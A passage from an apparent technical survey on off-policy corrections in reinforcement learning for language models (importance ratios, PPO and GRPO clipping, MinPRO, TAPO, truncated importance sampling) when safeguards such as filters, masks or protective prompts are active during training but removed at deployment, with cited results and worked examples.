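Small mismatches can have a similar effect if they occur at every token. Cai and colleagues model the log-ratios as independent and normally distributed with variance σ², and show that the variance of the product over t tokens is

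$$
e^{t\sigma^2}-1
$$

If the standard deviation is 0.1 per token, a typical mismatch of about 10%, the weight's second moment over 1,000 tokens is about 22,000. The median weight is only 0.007, and a few enormous weights keep the average at one. Do and colleagues note that whole-trajectory weights usually shrink as answers get longer, which gives long answers less influence in most batches. They consider this useful for keeping reasoning concise, but the shrinkage also means that most batches contain too few large weights to balance the small ones.

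An effective sample size computed from the batch can hide the problem. Swift's *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, a documentation page for a library that trains language models, gives a formula that divides each weight by the batch average before squaring. In the many leaky-filter batches that contain no C, all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size equals the batch size. In a batch of 100 with one C, it is about three. A high value may therefore mean only that the dangerous action hasn't been sampled yet.

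Swift also logs a sequence-level figure for the variance of the weights, based on the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product. In the example with a 10% mismatch, that figure would be about −0.01, while the true variance is about 22,000. The logged figure is useful for comparing training runs, but it doesn't measure how noisy an exact correction would be.

### Off-Context GRPO: training with hints and deploying without them

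The closest language-model test of a removed soft safeguard uses hints. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, trained models on mathematics problems that they could not solve alone. Part or all of a reference solution in the prompt made success more likely, but the deployed model would see only the problem. As with a protective prompt that developers later remove, the sampler had extra text in its context that the target lacked. The ratio for each token was

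$$
\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid g(x),y_{<t})}
$$

where x is the plain problem, g(x) is the problem with the hint, and π_old is the version of the model that wrote the answer. The hint appears only in the denominator. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) had already weighted hinted answers so that they would improve performance without the hint. *Beacon* (2026) uses the same ratio for models that reason about images.

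Agrawal and colleagues kept only the problems in the MATH dataset that a model failed in all 64 attempts, which left 595 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used the shortest hint that produced at least one success in eight tries. Training ran for four epochs with 16 answers per prompt, and PPO clipped each token's ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2.

Training on hinted answers as if the plain prompt had produced them made the gradient norm grow early on, and the reward then collapsed. Training with the ratio stayed stable. This comparison changes the estimator but keeps the hinted sampling, so it is good evidence that ignoring a large change of context can ruin a training run.

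The table also includes POPE, which keeps the hint in both the numerator and the denominator and so improves the model's answers with hints. Each cell gives two percentages of problems solved on a single try, first the average over three outside benchmarks and then the result on the hard training problems.

| Model | GRPO, no hints | POPE | Off-Context GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.8 / 1.0 | 30.3 / 6.8 | 31.7 / 6.2 |
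| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.5 / 1.0 | 24.0 / 6.1 | 25.2 / 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.6 / 1.8 | 17.9 / 2.9 | 19.4 / 2.5 |

Off-Context GRPO did best on the outside benchmarks at every model size. The 7B results average three training runs, while the results for the smaller models come from one run each. Two other methods that keep the hint in the numerator did worse than plain GRPO on the 3B and 1.5B models. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that larger models carry over more of what they learn from prompts with hints to prompts without them.

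The results on the training problems are less favourable. POPE solved more of them at all three model sizes, by a large margin at 3B. An estimator that improves answers to the plain prompt should have its clearest advantage on the problems it trained on, so the benchmark gains may come partly from gentler updates, because the ratio shrinks the credit for answers that depend heavily on the hint. For example, if a model solves a problem 1% of the time alone and 50% of the time with a hint, the exact whole-answer weight averages 0.02 on successes and 1.98 on failures.

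Agrawal and colleagues' training also departed from their theory. They prove that the estimate is unbiased when the weight covers the whole answer, but they trained with clipped single-token ratios. They also sampled with top-p 0.95, so the theorem's support condition did not strictly hold. Their variance bound grows with the length of the hint, not the answer, but it applies to one token's ratio, whereas the weight for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios. *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) attributes instability in earlier methods to hints that reveal part of the solution, and replaces them with hints about strategy, which shift the model's probabilities less.

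A hint is also an easier case than most safeguards because it makes the important outcome more common, whereas a safeguard makes harmful outcomes rare. Importance sampling can reduce variance when the sampler concentrates on the outcomes that matter. In the three-action example, C contributes 0.2 to the second moment when the bare policy samples. A prompt that raised C's probability to 0.5 would lower that contribution to 0.08, while the leaky filter raises it to 20. The success of Off-Context GRPO is therefore encouraging for inoculation-like prompts that elicit a behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence for prompts that suppress one.

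### Approximating the prefix weight: MinPRO and TAPO

Several methods try to keep some of the prefix correction without its full variance. Siboni raises the product of the earlier ratios to a power α between 0 and 1, so that α = 0 gives the token ratio and α = 1 the exact prefix weight. In the six-token test, the exact weight estimated the improvement in return with about ten times the mean squared error of the token ratio. With α = 0.25, the error was 32% below the token ratio's, and the cosine with the true gradient rose from 0.20 to 0.53. On difficult scheduling tasks, correcting briefly at the start sped up learning when the trainer reused each batch heavily. Correcting throughout did not help or did harm.

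MinPRO, from Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, multiplies the current token's ratio by the smallest earlier one:

$$
\rho_{1:t}\approx\rho_t\,\min_{i<t}\rho_i
$$

Lei and colleagues cap the result at five. They tested it on stale data by training Qwen3 models on mathematics with answers at least 32 updates old. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the 8B model scored 59.4 with MinPRO, 58.7 with M2PO (a clipping method designed for stale data) and 46.4 with GRPO. The 14B model scored 62.6, 62.1 and 51.6. Even with answers 256 to 271 updates old, the 8B model reached 57.2.

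They also compared several ways of combining the ratios, using answers at least 64 updates old:

| Weight | Average score |
|---|---|
| Current ratio times smallest earlier ratio (MinPRO) | 58.3 |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 57.3 |
| Current token ratio only, capped (CISPO) | 56.6 |
| Arithmetic mean of the ratios | 54.0 |
| Product of the ratios | 52.7 |

The theoretically correct product did worst, even though the cap limited its largest values. In long answers, the product's variance evidently did more harm than the token ratio's bias.

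TAPO (Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization), Cai and colleagues' method, uses the geometric mean of all the ratios up to the current token. Under their model of the ratios, the variance of this mean at token t falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, while the variance of the ratios' product grows exponentially. The clipping window narrows along the answer, from 0.2 on either side of one to less than 0.001. With Qwen3-8B, TAPO averaged 41.0 on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.5 for RIPO, the best of the other methods, and 27.7 for GRPO. On four programming benchmarks, TAPO scored 58.6, RIPO 57.2 and GRPO 52.4. TAPO also beat GRPO on mathematics with smaller models, scoring 14.6 against 11.1 at 1.7B and 29.5 against 24.2 at 4B.

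In the ablation, training with the exact product was highly unstable, and removing excessive ratios before multiplying did not prevent a collapse. Both teams report each method's best checkpoint, and Lei and colleagues chose theirs by its score on the evaluation benchmarks, so leads of a point or less over the next-best method could be due to chance. The advantage over GRPO is much larger.

These experiments involve many small gaps between versions of one model. A safeguard may instead cause one large gap, which changes how the approximations behave. Suppose the leaky filter acts once in a 1,000-token answer, the model samples C, and every other ratio is one. The correct prefix weight afterwards is 100. MinPRO uses the smallest earlier ratio, which is one whenever the prefix contains any other token, so it loses the correction completely. TAPO uses the geometric mean, which is 1.005 at the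 end of the answer, so it loses nearly all of the correction.

Both approximations work better when a mask is added after training. A blocked token has a ratio of zero, so the minimum and the geometric mean are also zero from that point on, and the rest of the answer correctly has no effect on the update. The remaining tokens get weights close to one, whereas their exact weights would rise towards 23,000. This avoids the enormous variance but gives late tokens too little influence. MinPRO or TAPO may suit a safeguard added after training, though neither paper tests one.

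### Recording the true sampling probabilities

All of these weights divide by the sampler's probability of choosing the action, so the logged probability has to include the safeguard's effect. With the leaky filter, the log should give C a probability of 0.002. If it records the bare policy's 0.2 instead, the ratio is one and the correction disappears without an error message. Some software makes this mistake easy. Swift's filter for discarding stale answers, for example, uses the sampler's logged probabilities when they are available and the old policy's when they are missing. That substitution is reasonable for a small engine mismatch, but it would leave a safeguard's effect out of the calculation.

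If the log lacks the right probabilities, a developer can sometimes recompute them. If the safeguard is a protective prompt or activation steering, the developer can run the saved weights over the recorded answer with it switched on. This gives the denominator that Agrawal and colleagues use for hints. If the safeguard changed partway through an answer, each token needs the probability from the settings that produced it. Tong and colleagues show that the estimate remains unbiased when every trajectory has its own sampling policy in this way.

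Sometimes the log doesn't record whether the safeguard was on. If the developer knows how often each setting was used, the denominator can be a mixture:

$$
\mu_{\text{mix}}(\tau)=\sum_j\alpha_j\,\mu_j(\tau)
$$

where α_j is the share of trajectories that came from setting j. When the setting is fixed for a whole run, the mixture has to combine whole-trajectory probabilities. Mixing them separately at each step would describe a different sampler.

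Weighting by the mixture can be better even when the settings are known. Suppose half the samples come from the leaky filter and half from the bare policy. Weighting each sample by its own sampler gives an average second moment of about 10.8. Weighting by the mixture instead gives C a probability of 0.101 and lowers the second moment to 1.11, so 100 samples have an effective sample size of about 90. Tong and colleagues cite a theorem that this choice, known as the balance heuristic, is close to optimal among unbiased ways of combining such samples. However, half the runs have no protection, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

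A human supervisor's decisions don't come with probabilities to log. A developer can fit a model that predicts when the supervisor intervenes, but its errors matter most for actions the supervisor almost always stops. If action C's true sampling probability is 0.002 and the model estimates 0.004, each sample of C gets half the weight it should. The developer would know these probabilities by design if they recorded when the supervisor would have intervened and let a small random share of the harmless cases proceed.

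## Clipped-ratio objectives: PPO, GRPO and their variants

Most policy-gradient training uses neither the full-trajectory weight nor the prefix weight. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and its relatives keep only the ratio for the current action, and they ignore a sample once that ratio has moved too far in the direction the update pushes it. This rule, called the clip, was designed to limit how far one batch of data can move the policy. That is a narrower job than making off-policy data usable, which the clip often gets credit for.

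### The clip and its four cases

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several gradient steps on each batch. With the ordinary policy gradient, this often changed the policy so much in one go that it ruined performance. PPO instead maximises

$$
\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\Big],\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}
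$$

where A is the advantage, π_old is the policy at the start of the batch, and the clip function moves a ratio outside the window to the nearest edge. The usual ε is 0.2, so the window runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Inside it, a sample's gradient is ρA∇log π. Outside it, the result depends on whether the action was rewarded (positive advantage) or punished (negative advantage).

| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio above 1.2 |
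|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | Kept, with weight ρ | Gradient is zero |
| Punished | Gradient is zero | Kept, with weight ρ and no upper limit |

The minimum is always the more pessimistic of the two terms. Once a rewarded action has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective. But if a punished action has become more likely, perhaps as a side effect of other updates, its sample still contributes a gradient that lowers its probability, and that gradient grows with the ratio.

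At the first step after sampling, π_θ equals π_old and every ratio is one, so the clip has no effect until the policy starts to change. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks with three seeds each, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The unclipped objective averaged −0.39, the clipped objective with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best of several KL penalties averaged 0.74. All the data came fresh from π_old, so the experiment is evidence about the size of updates, not about a lasting gap between the sampling policy and the policy being trained.

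GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) keeps PPO's clipping but drops its learned value function. It samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is used as the advantage for every token in that answer.

### What the denominator changes

If a safeguard was on during sampling, the ratio's denominator could be the probability under either the old bare policy or the sampling policy, which includes the safeguard. The table compares these two choices for the leaky filter, which lets C through one time in a hundred and is absent at deployment. A earns 1 and B earns 0. The baseline is the average reward in the data, as in GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Each cell gives the average first update to the logits of A, B and C.

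| Update | If C earns −5 | If C earns +5 |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient for the bare policy | +0.75, +0.15, −0.90 | −0.25, −0.45, +0.70 |
| Old bare policy in the denominator | +0.24, −0.23, −0.01 | +0.23, −0.24, +0.01 |
| Sampling policy in the denominator | +0.75, +0.15, −0.90 | +0.19, −0.19, +0.001 |
| Sampling policy, with a dual clip | +0.19, −0.19, −0.002 | +0.19, −0.19, +0.001 |

If the denominator is the old bare policy, every ratio starts at one and doesn't correct for the safeguard. C makes up one sample in 500 and gets a weight of one, so when it gets a reward of −5, the update to its logit is 80 times too small. Further steps on the same batch don't help, because the ratio only compares the policy with its earlier version.

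With the sampling policy in the denominator, the ratios start at about 0.80 for A and B and at 100 for C. If C earns −5, PPO keeps its full weight because the clip doesn't cap the ratio when the advantage is negative, so the first update is exact on average. The update is also as noisy as any exact correction, since a batch of 100 with a single C gives C five times its proper influence.

If C earns +5, its ratio is already far above the clipping window before the first update, so clipping removes its gradient. PPO can therefore learn that a suppressed action is bad but not that it is good. This is safer than the reverse when the safeguard suppresses harmful actions.

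The dual clip, a common addition, removes this benefit. It sets a second limit on the ratio, often 3, above which a punished action's gradient is zero. Xie, Boluki and colleagues (2026) note in *Ratio-Free Policy Optimization* that in verl, a widely used training library, only the dual clip restrains punished tokens with high ratios. With the dual clip on, C contributes nothing to the update, whatever its reward.

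A hard mask keeps C out of the data and gives every allowed action a ratio equal to the pass rate. If the pass rate is below 0.8, the clip discards punished samples and keeps rewarded ones, starting at the first step. Suppose the bare policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the mask blocks C, so the pass rate is 0.7. Without the clip, the weighted update would be (+0.17, −0.17, 0). The clip discards B's samples, which changes the update to (+0.10, −0.05, −0.05).

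Learning only from successes lowers the logit of every other action, including C. This is the right direction if C is dangerous, but the update would be the same if C were the best action available. The clip also prevents a baseline that is too high from moving probability towards blocked actions, because that shift comes from punished samples. However, the clipping window no longer limits the update as intended. A's ratio starts at 0.7 and can rise to 1.2, so A's probability can grow by 71% in one batch before the clip stops it, compared with 20% on fresh data.

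Adding the mask after training can stop learning completely. In the original example, where C earns −5, the data come from the bare policy, and the ratio is 1.25 for A and B and zero for C. C lowers the average reward in the data to −0.5, so A and B both have positive advantages. Their ratios are above the window, so the clip removes their gradients. C has a negative advantage and a ratio below the window, so it contributes nothing either, and the whole batch produces no gradient. Using the guarded average of 0.625 as the baseline makes B's advantage negative, which restores an update in the right direction at about 63% of its proper size. Any mask that blocks more than a sixth of the bare policy's probability pushes the ratios of the allowed actions above the window.

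Developers can choose a denominator without noticing. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) describes a "bypass" setting that uses the sampler's logged probabilities as π_old, which saves a pass through the model. Under a safeguard, this setting moves training from the table's second row to its third or fourth.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) instead recommends using the student model's own probabilities in the denominator when training on trajectories written by a different company's model. The two models split text into different tokens, so a ratio between their probabilities would be meaningless. The clip still works with this denominator, but nothing corrects for the difference between the two models.

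### Decoupled PPO: one policy for each job

In ordinary PPO, π_old has two jobs. It corrects for where the data came from, and it marks the centre of the window that limits the update. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, gave the jobs to separate policies:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}\,\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\Big],\qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{prox}}(a\mid s)}
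$$

The proximal policy π_prox is a recent frozen copy of the learner. The first factor corrects for the difference between the sampler and this copy, and stays constant while the learner trains on the batch. The clip then depends only on how far the learner has moved from the copy. When Hilton and colleagues ran PPO on data from several iterations earlier, performance degraded quickly unless they separated the proximal policy from the sampling policy.

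For the leaky filter, the first factor is 100 for C and about 0.80 for A and B, and r starts at one for all three. The clip therefore discards nothing in the first update, which matches the true gradient on average whether C earns −5 or +5. With decoupling, the clip no longer applies to the factor of 100, so the developer has to decide separately whether to limit it. Decoupling does not reduce the variance, because that factor is still there.

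*The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) applies this design to train a model on answers written with a suggested strategy in the prompt, for deployment without the suggestion. The first factor is the old model's probability of the whole answer under the plain prompt divided by its probability under the strategy prompt, with limits on the logarithm of this ratio. The clip compares the new and old models under the plain prompt only. The same code would work for a protective prompt that developers later remove. The method also computes advantages separately for each strategy because success rates differ between strategies. Guarded and unguarded runs would need separate baselines for the same reason.

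The clearest measurement of decoupling's benefit comes from *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied image and video generation. It mixed one stored image into some groups of fresh ones to reuse good past results. When the stored image's original sampler was in the ratio's denominator, the clip discarded over 40% of the reused samples. With the decoupled objective and a weight for the whole trajectory, it discarded 11.8%. On average, training took about 34% as many steps as the on-policy method to reach the same performance, though part of that reduction comes from reusing good images, which would have helped with any estimator.

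The *OP-GRPO* correction is biased despite its weights. The buffer keeps the highest-reward trajectory from each group, so the stored trajectories are not random draws from the policy that generated them. The weights account for the old policy but not for this selection. A monitor that deletes suspicious runs before training creates the same problem, because the logged probabilities come from the model alone and don't account for the monitor's deletions.

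Zhang, Li and colleagues also had to leave out the last steps of each stored trajectory. Image generation becomes nearly deterministic there, so tiny numerical differences produce extreme ratios. A backup controller that always issues almost the same command could produce similarly extreme ratios.

*IMPACT* (Luo, Yao and colleagues, 2019) tested a different compromise on simulated robots. Many workers collected data with slightly outdated copies of the policy, and the learner used PPO's clip with one of three denominators in the probability ratio. Using a frozen copy of the learner led to sudden drops in performance partway through training. Using the worker's own policy gave stable training but poor results. The best denominator was the larger of the frozen copy's probability and a fixed fraction of the worker's.

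This compromise would not correct for a safeguard. The frozen copy gives C a probability of 0.2 and the filtered sampler gives it 0.002, so the denominator is the larger value, 0.2, and the ratio is one. Luo and colleagues' rule changes the denominator only for actions the sampler takes much more often than the learner would, but the most important actions under a safeguard are those the sampler takes too rarely.

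### GSPO and CISPO

GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) replaces the token ratios with a single ratio for the whole answer y of T tokens:

$$
\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T}
$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and GSPO clips it to a much narrower window than PPO's. As in TAPO, the mean avoids very large ratios but dilutes a safeguard's effect, so a single C in an otherwise matching 1,000-token answer raises the ratio only to about 1.005. Depending on the window, GSPO either treats the answer as nearly on-policy or, if the answer was rewarded, discards all 1,000 tokens. Either way, it can't give the answer a weight near 100.

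CISPO caps the token ratio and uses it to weight the gradient, which it never drops. With a cap of 5, a rewarded C would get a weight of 5, whereas PPO would ignore it. This makes CISPO a form of truncated importance sampling.

### Discarding whole answers

Some developers use the ratios to decide which answers to train on at all. DeepSeek adds such a rule to GRPO for DeepSeek-V3.2. It drops an answer if the answer was punished and

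$$
\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}>\delta
$$

where π_old is the probability that the generation software returned and δ is a threshold. In words, it ignores failures that the current model has become unlikely to produce. DeepSeek's reasoning is that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and that failures far from its current behaviour can mislead it. DeepSeek reports that the rule improved stability in some training runs that would otherwise have been unstable.

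If developers generate answers with a protective prompt and later remove the prompt, this rule trains the deployed model on the successful answers that only the prompted model was likely to write, but drops the failed ones. PPO's clip has a similar effect under a mask with a low pass rate, but this rule applies to whole answers.

An average of log-ratios can also be small when the differences are large, because token ratios of 10 and 0.1 cancel out. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (*CARM*, 2026) therefore average the absolute values of the log-ratios and reject an answer if this average is too large, whether the answer was rewarded or punished. They trained two models on mathematics and averaged their scores over four benchmarks. The columns show the scores with no answer mask, with a mask based on the geometric mean, and with CARM.

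| Model | No mask | Geometric mean | CARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 43.7 | 61.6 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.4 |

Both masks can reject most of a batch. In one batch of 1,024 answers from a run without masking, the geometric-mean rule rejected 669 at a threshold of 1.005, and CARM rejected 863 at a threshold of 1.02.

Neither rule reliably detects a safeguard that acts once. If the rest of the answer matches, a single C with a ratio of 100 adds 4.6 to the sum of absolute log-ratios, so at a threshold of 1.02, CARM rejects the answer only if it is shorter than about 233 tokens. A mask based on each answer's worst position, such as Trust Region Masking, would be more likely to detect the filter in an answer of any length. But Trust Region Masking scored 3.5 points below CARM in the 9B experiment, where the mismatch came from staleness and software.

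Detecting the safeguard would not solve the problem. Masking out every answer the safeguard affected leaves only data from situations where it made no difference, and the deployed model least needs training to work without the safeguard in those situations.

### Are the importance weights dispensable?

Several experiments suggest that most of the benefit comes from clipping and that weighting tokens by the ratio is unnecessary. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the two parts separately by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics with stale data, using three versions of the update. The first used both clipping and ratio weights, the second used the ratio only to decide which tokens to discard and gave the rest a weight of one, and the third was plain REINFORCE. With the standard clipping window, the first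 two performed almost identically to each other and to GRPO, while plain REINFORCE collapsed. Widening the window to ratios from 0.4 to 3 made the version without weights learn faster, and it stayed stable in every setting except the one where all the data came from the initial model.

The weights made so little difference because most of the ratios that the standard clip keeps lie between 0.8 and 1.2. Replacing them with one therefore changes a typical sample's influence by at most a quarter.

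Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, also found the clip essential. Hou trained a one-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2, on the same kind of problem and used each batch of 256 answers for 32 consecutive updates. The final accuracies of two seeds were:

| Treatment of stale data | Seed 0 | Seed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Ratio without a clip | 48.0% | 46.3% |
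| GRPO's clipped ratio | 53.8% | 52.1% |
| GSPO | 52.3% | 53.1% |

The on-policy reference reached 52.6%, so both clipped methods recovered all of the lost performance. Using the ratio alone did no better than ignoring the staleness, and did worse on one seed. Hou did not test clipping without the weights, so the experiment supports clipping but doesn't show that the weights are unnecessary.

Xie and colleagues found that weights can do harm. Their method, RFPO (Ratio-Free Policy Optimization), gives every token a weight of one and discards a token once its probability has moved by more than 0.1 in the direction its advantage favours. They trained Qwen3-4B with different numbers of updates per batch. Each table cell gives accuracy on mathematics, then coding.

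| Updates per batch | GRPO | RFPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.9% / 67% | – |
| 8 | 86.1% / 38% | 87.3% / 67% |
| 32 | 82.4% / 24% | 87.5% / 67% |

With one update per batch, the two methods are nearly the same algorithm. At 32 updates per batch, Xie and colleagues also combined each weighting with each kind of clip. On coding, both versions weighted by the ratio collapsed, while the other two stayed stable. GSPO also did badly, scoring 70.2% on mathematics and 27% on coding, although it had recovered the whole loss in Hou's test. Answer length may explain the difference, since Hou's model wrote answers of little more than 100 tokens, while Xie and colleagues allowed thousands.

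Xie and colleagues blame the case in which PPO sets no upper limit on the ratio, which arises when a token has a negative advantage. If one update accidentally raises such a token's probability enough to push its ratio above 1.2, the next update is larger. They compared the ratio-weighted and ratio-free gradient estimates with a fresh on-policy gradient at two checkpoints. After 16 or more updates on a batch, the weighted estimate's mean squared error was up to 2.5 times that of the ratio-free estimate. After four to eight updates, the weighted estimate was more accurate at one of the checkpoints.

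Verl's bypass setting, which divides by the sampler's own probabilities, hurt GRPO even more. With eight updates per batch, it cut GRPO's accuracy from 86.1% to 71.8% on mathematics and from 38% to 4% on coding, while RFPO lost less than one percentage point on either. Together with the results from *OP-GRPO* and *IMPACT*, this is fairly strong evidence against using the sampling policy directly as the denominator of PPO's clipped ratio, even though importance sampling calls for that denominator.

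All three studies that question the weights used data from the same model, a few updates old or from slightly different software. Xie and colleagues' own formula shows why the result need not extend to safeguards. The error from leaving out the weights is

$$
\sum_a\big(\pi_\theta(a)-\mu(a)\big)\,A(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)
$$

With fresh data, the difference between π_θ and μ starts at zero, and clipping keeps it small by limiting the updates. The leaky filter makes the difference 0.198 for C before training begins. When C's reward is −5, the resulting error on C's logit is −0.89, nearly as large as the true gradient of −0.90. Limiting the updates can't reduce this error because it exists before the first update.

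Yao and colleagues give an example in which unweighted training goes wrong. Three actions earn 0, 0.8 and 1, and the sampler picks them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The average reward is 0.58, so training pushes the second action up by 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.132 and the third by 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042. The policy settles on the second action because the sampler rarely tries the third, which is the best. A safeguard that suppresses an action produces this situation on every batch, and a clip centred on the latest policy would slow the drift without changing its direction. Yao and colleagues say their experiments focus on data from older versions of the policy, and they leave other sources to future work.

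The hint experiments are the closest test with a large, lasting gap, and they gave the opposite result. The reward collapsed when Agrawal and colleagues left out the correction ratio, but not when they used it. Clipping could not have prevented the collapse, because they made only one update per batch. The ratio between the new and old models under the plain prompt was therefore always one, so it was never clipped.

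In the corrected run, for the same reason, the clip acted only on the difference between the two prompts. It discarded tokens in failed answers that the hint had made over 25% more likely, and tokens in successful answers that the hint had made over about 17% less likely. The experiment therefore shows that ignoring the hint is harmful, but not whether the weights or the discarding kept training stable. Separating those two effects would require running Yao and colleagues' version with the clip but no weights on hinted answers, with the hinted probabilities in the denominator.

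## Truncated importance sampling

PPO's clip discards some samples altogether. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) keeps every sample and limits only its weight, replacing the ratio ρ with a cap c whenever ρ is larger:

$$
\hat g=\min(\rho,c)\,(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)
$$

The denominator of ρ is the sampling policy's probability, including the effect of any safeguard. Language-model developers use TIS mainly to correct for engine mismatch and stale data, typically with caps between 2 and 10.

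### What the cap removes

Ratios below the cap stay as they are, so all the bias comes from actions above it. With full support, the average update is

$$
\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\min(\rho,c)(r-b)\nabla\log\pi\big]=\nabla J_{\text{bare}}-\sum_{a:\,\rho(a)>c}\big(\pi(a)-c\,\mu(a)\big)\big(r(a)-b\big)\nabla\log\pi(a)
$$

The factor π(a) − cμ(a) is the weight that the cap takes away from action a. In return, the cap limits the variance. The square of min(ρ, c) never exceeds cρ, and ρ averages one, so

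$$
\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\min(\rho,c)^2\big]\le c
$$

If importance weights are capped at c and the rest of the update never exceeds a size B, the variance of an average over n samples is at most cB²/n, however far apart the two policies are. More data reduces the variance but not the bias. In a series of blog posts, Li and Liu (2025) write that bias pushes the optimiser towards the wrong solution, while variance makes training stall.

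The table shows results for several caps on the importance weights when the leaky filter is on in training and off at deployment. As before, A earns 1, B earns 0 and C earns −5, and the baseline is the average reward in the data.

| Rule | C's weight kept | C's part of the second moment | Average update to A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 2 | 2% | 0.008 | +0.20, −0.18, −0.02 |
| Cap of 10 | 10% | 0.2 | +0.24, −0.15, −0.09 |
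| Cap of 50 | 50% | 5 | +0.47, −0.02, −0.45 |
| No cap (exact) | 100% | 20 | +0.75, +0.15, −0.90 |

With a cap of 2, the estimator is stable, but its update to the logit of C, the behaviour the safeguard suppressed, is about 46 times too small. Ignoring the safeguard entirely would make that update 80 times too small. The update to B's logit has the wrong sign unless the cap exceeds about 55.

This happens because, by the bias formula, the cap in effect gives the removed weight a reward equal to the baseline. Here, 2% of C's probability gets a reward of −5 and the other 98% gets the baseline of 0.61, so the policy learns as if C's reward were about +0.50.

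A larger cap makes sense when there is more data. For C's total weight, the cap with the lowest mean squared error is about 17 in a batch of 100, 67 in a batch of 1,000 and 95 in a batch of 10,000. A developer who copies a cap of 2 from an engine-mismatch recipe therefore loses far more signal than is needed to control the variance.

### Truncating and masking

Masked importance sampling gives a sample above the cap a weight of zero instead of c. In the example, masking ratios above 2 removes all of the action's weight, which turns the leaky filter into a hard mask, and the average update becomes (+0.19, −0.19, −0.002). Some versions, such as IcePop, also drop samples whose ratio is too low.

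Masking is reasonable if an extreme ratio suggests a corrupted sample, as it may when two programs compute different probabilities because of rounding. But when a safeguard is on during sampling, an extreme ratio usually marks one of the few observations of the suppressed behaviour, so masking discards much of the little evidence about what that behaviour leads to.

Truncation also treats good and bad outcomes alike, unlike PPO's clip. If C earned +5, a cap of 2 would again keep 2% of its weight.

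### Capping tokens or whole answers

A token-level cap limits each token's ratio separately, while a sequence-level cap limits the product of the ratios over the whole answer. Suppose a 1,000-token answer begins with C, which has a ratio of 100, and every other token has a ratio of 1. The exact weight for every token is then 100. A token-level cap of 2 gives C a weight of 2 and the other tokens a weight of 1, so the later tokens' weights do not account for how rarely the sampler begins with C. A sequence-level cap of 2 gives all 1,000 tokens a weight of 2.

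Ordinary noise in the log-ratios also triggers sequence-level caps. If the log-ratios have a standard deviation of 0.1 per token, a token-level cap of 2 almost never applies. Over 1,000 tokens, though, a few very large products make up most of the total weight, and a sequence-level cap of 2 removes about 84% of that total. A cap high enough to keep most of the weight would also restore most of the variance.

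### Truncation and hard masks

If a hard mask is on during sampling and off at deployment, every sampled action has a ratio equal to the pass rate Z. This ratio is at most 1, and so is the product of the ratios over a whole answer, so a cap of 1 or more never changes either. Truncation therefore doesn't change the estimate, which still lacks the contribution of the blocked actions.

When the mask is applied only after training, allowed actions have a ratio of 1/Z, and the cap lowers that ratio wherever 1/Z exceeds it. In the example, 1/Z is 1.25, so a cap of 2 changes nothing. On the largest µRTS map, the same cap would reduce an untrained policy's weight from about 330 to 2.

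This bias is milder than the one from removing a leaky filter. All the allowed actions in a state share the same ratio, so capping it scales that state's whole contribution by cZ without changing its direction, provided the update uses the guarded policy's score. With a cap of 2, states where the mask blocks more than half of the bare policy's probability get too little influence. Discarding samples with ratios above 2, instead of capping them, would remove those states from training altogether.

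### Engine mismatch and 8-bit sampling

TIS is now popular for language models largely because of a 2025 blog post by Yao, Liu and colleagues. They found that engine mismatch can be so extreme that the text-generation program assigns some tokens a probability of 1 while the training program assigns them 0. With Qwen2.5-32B, truncated ratios worked better than ordinary training.

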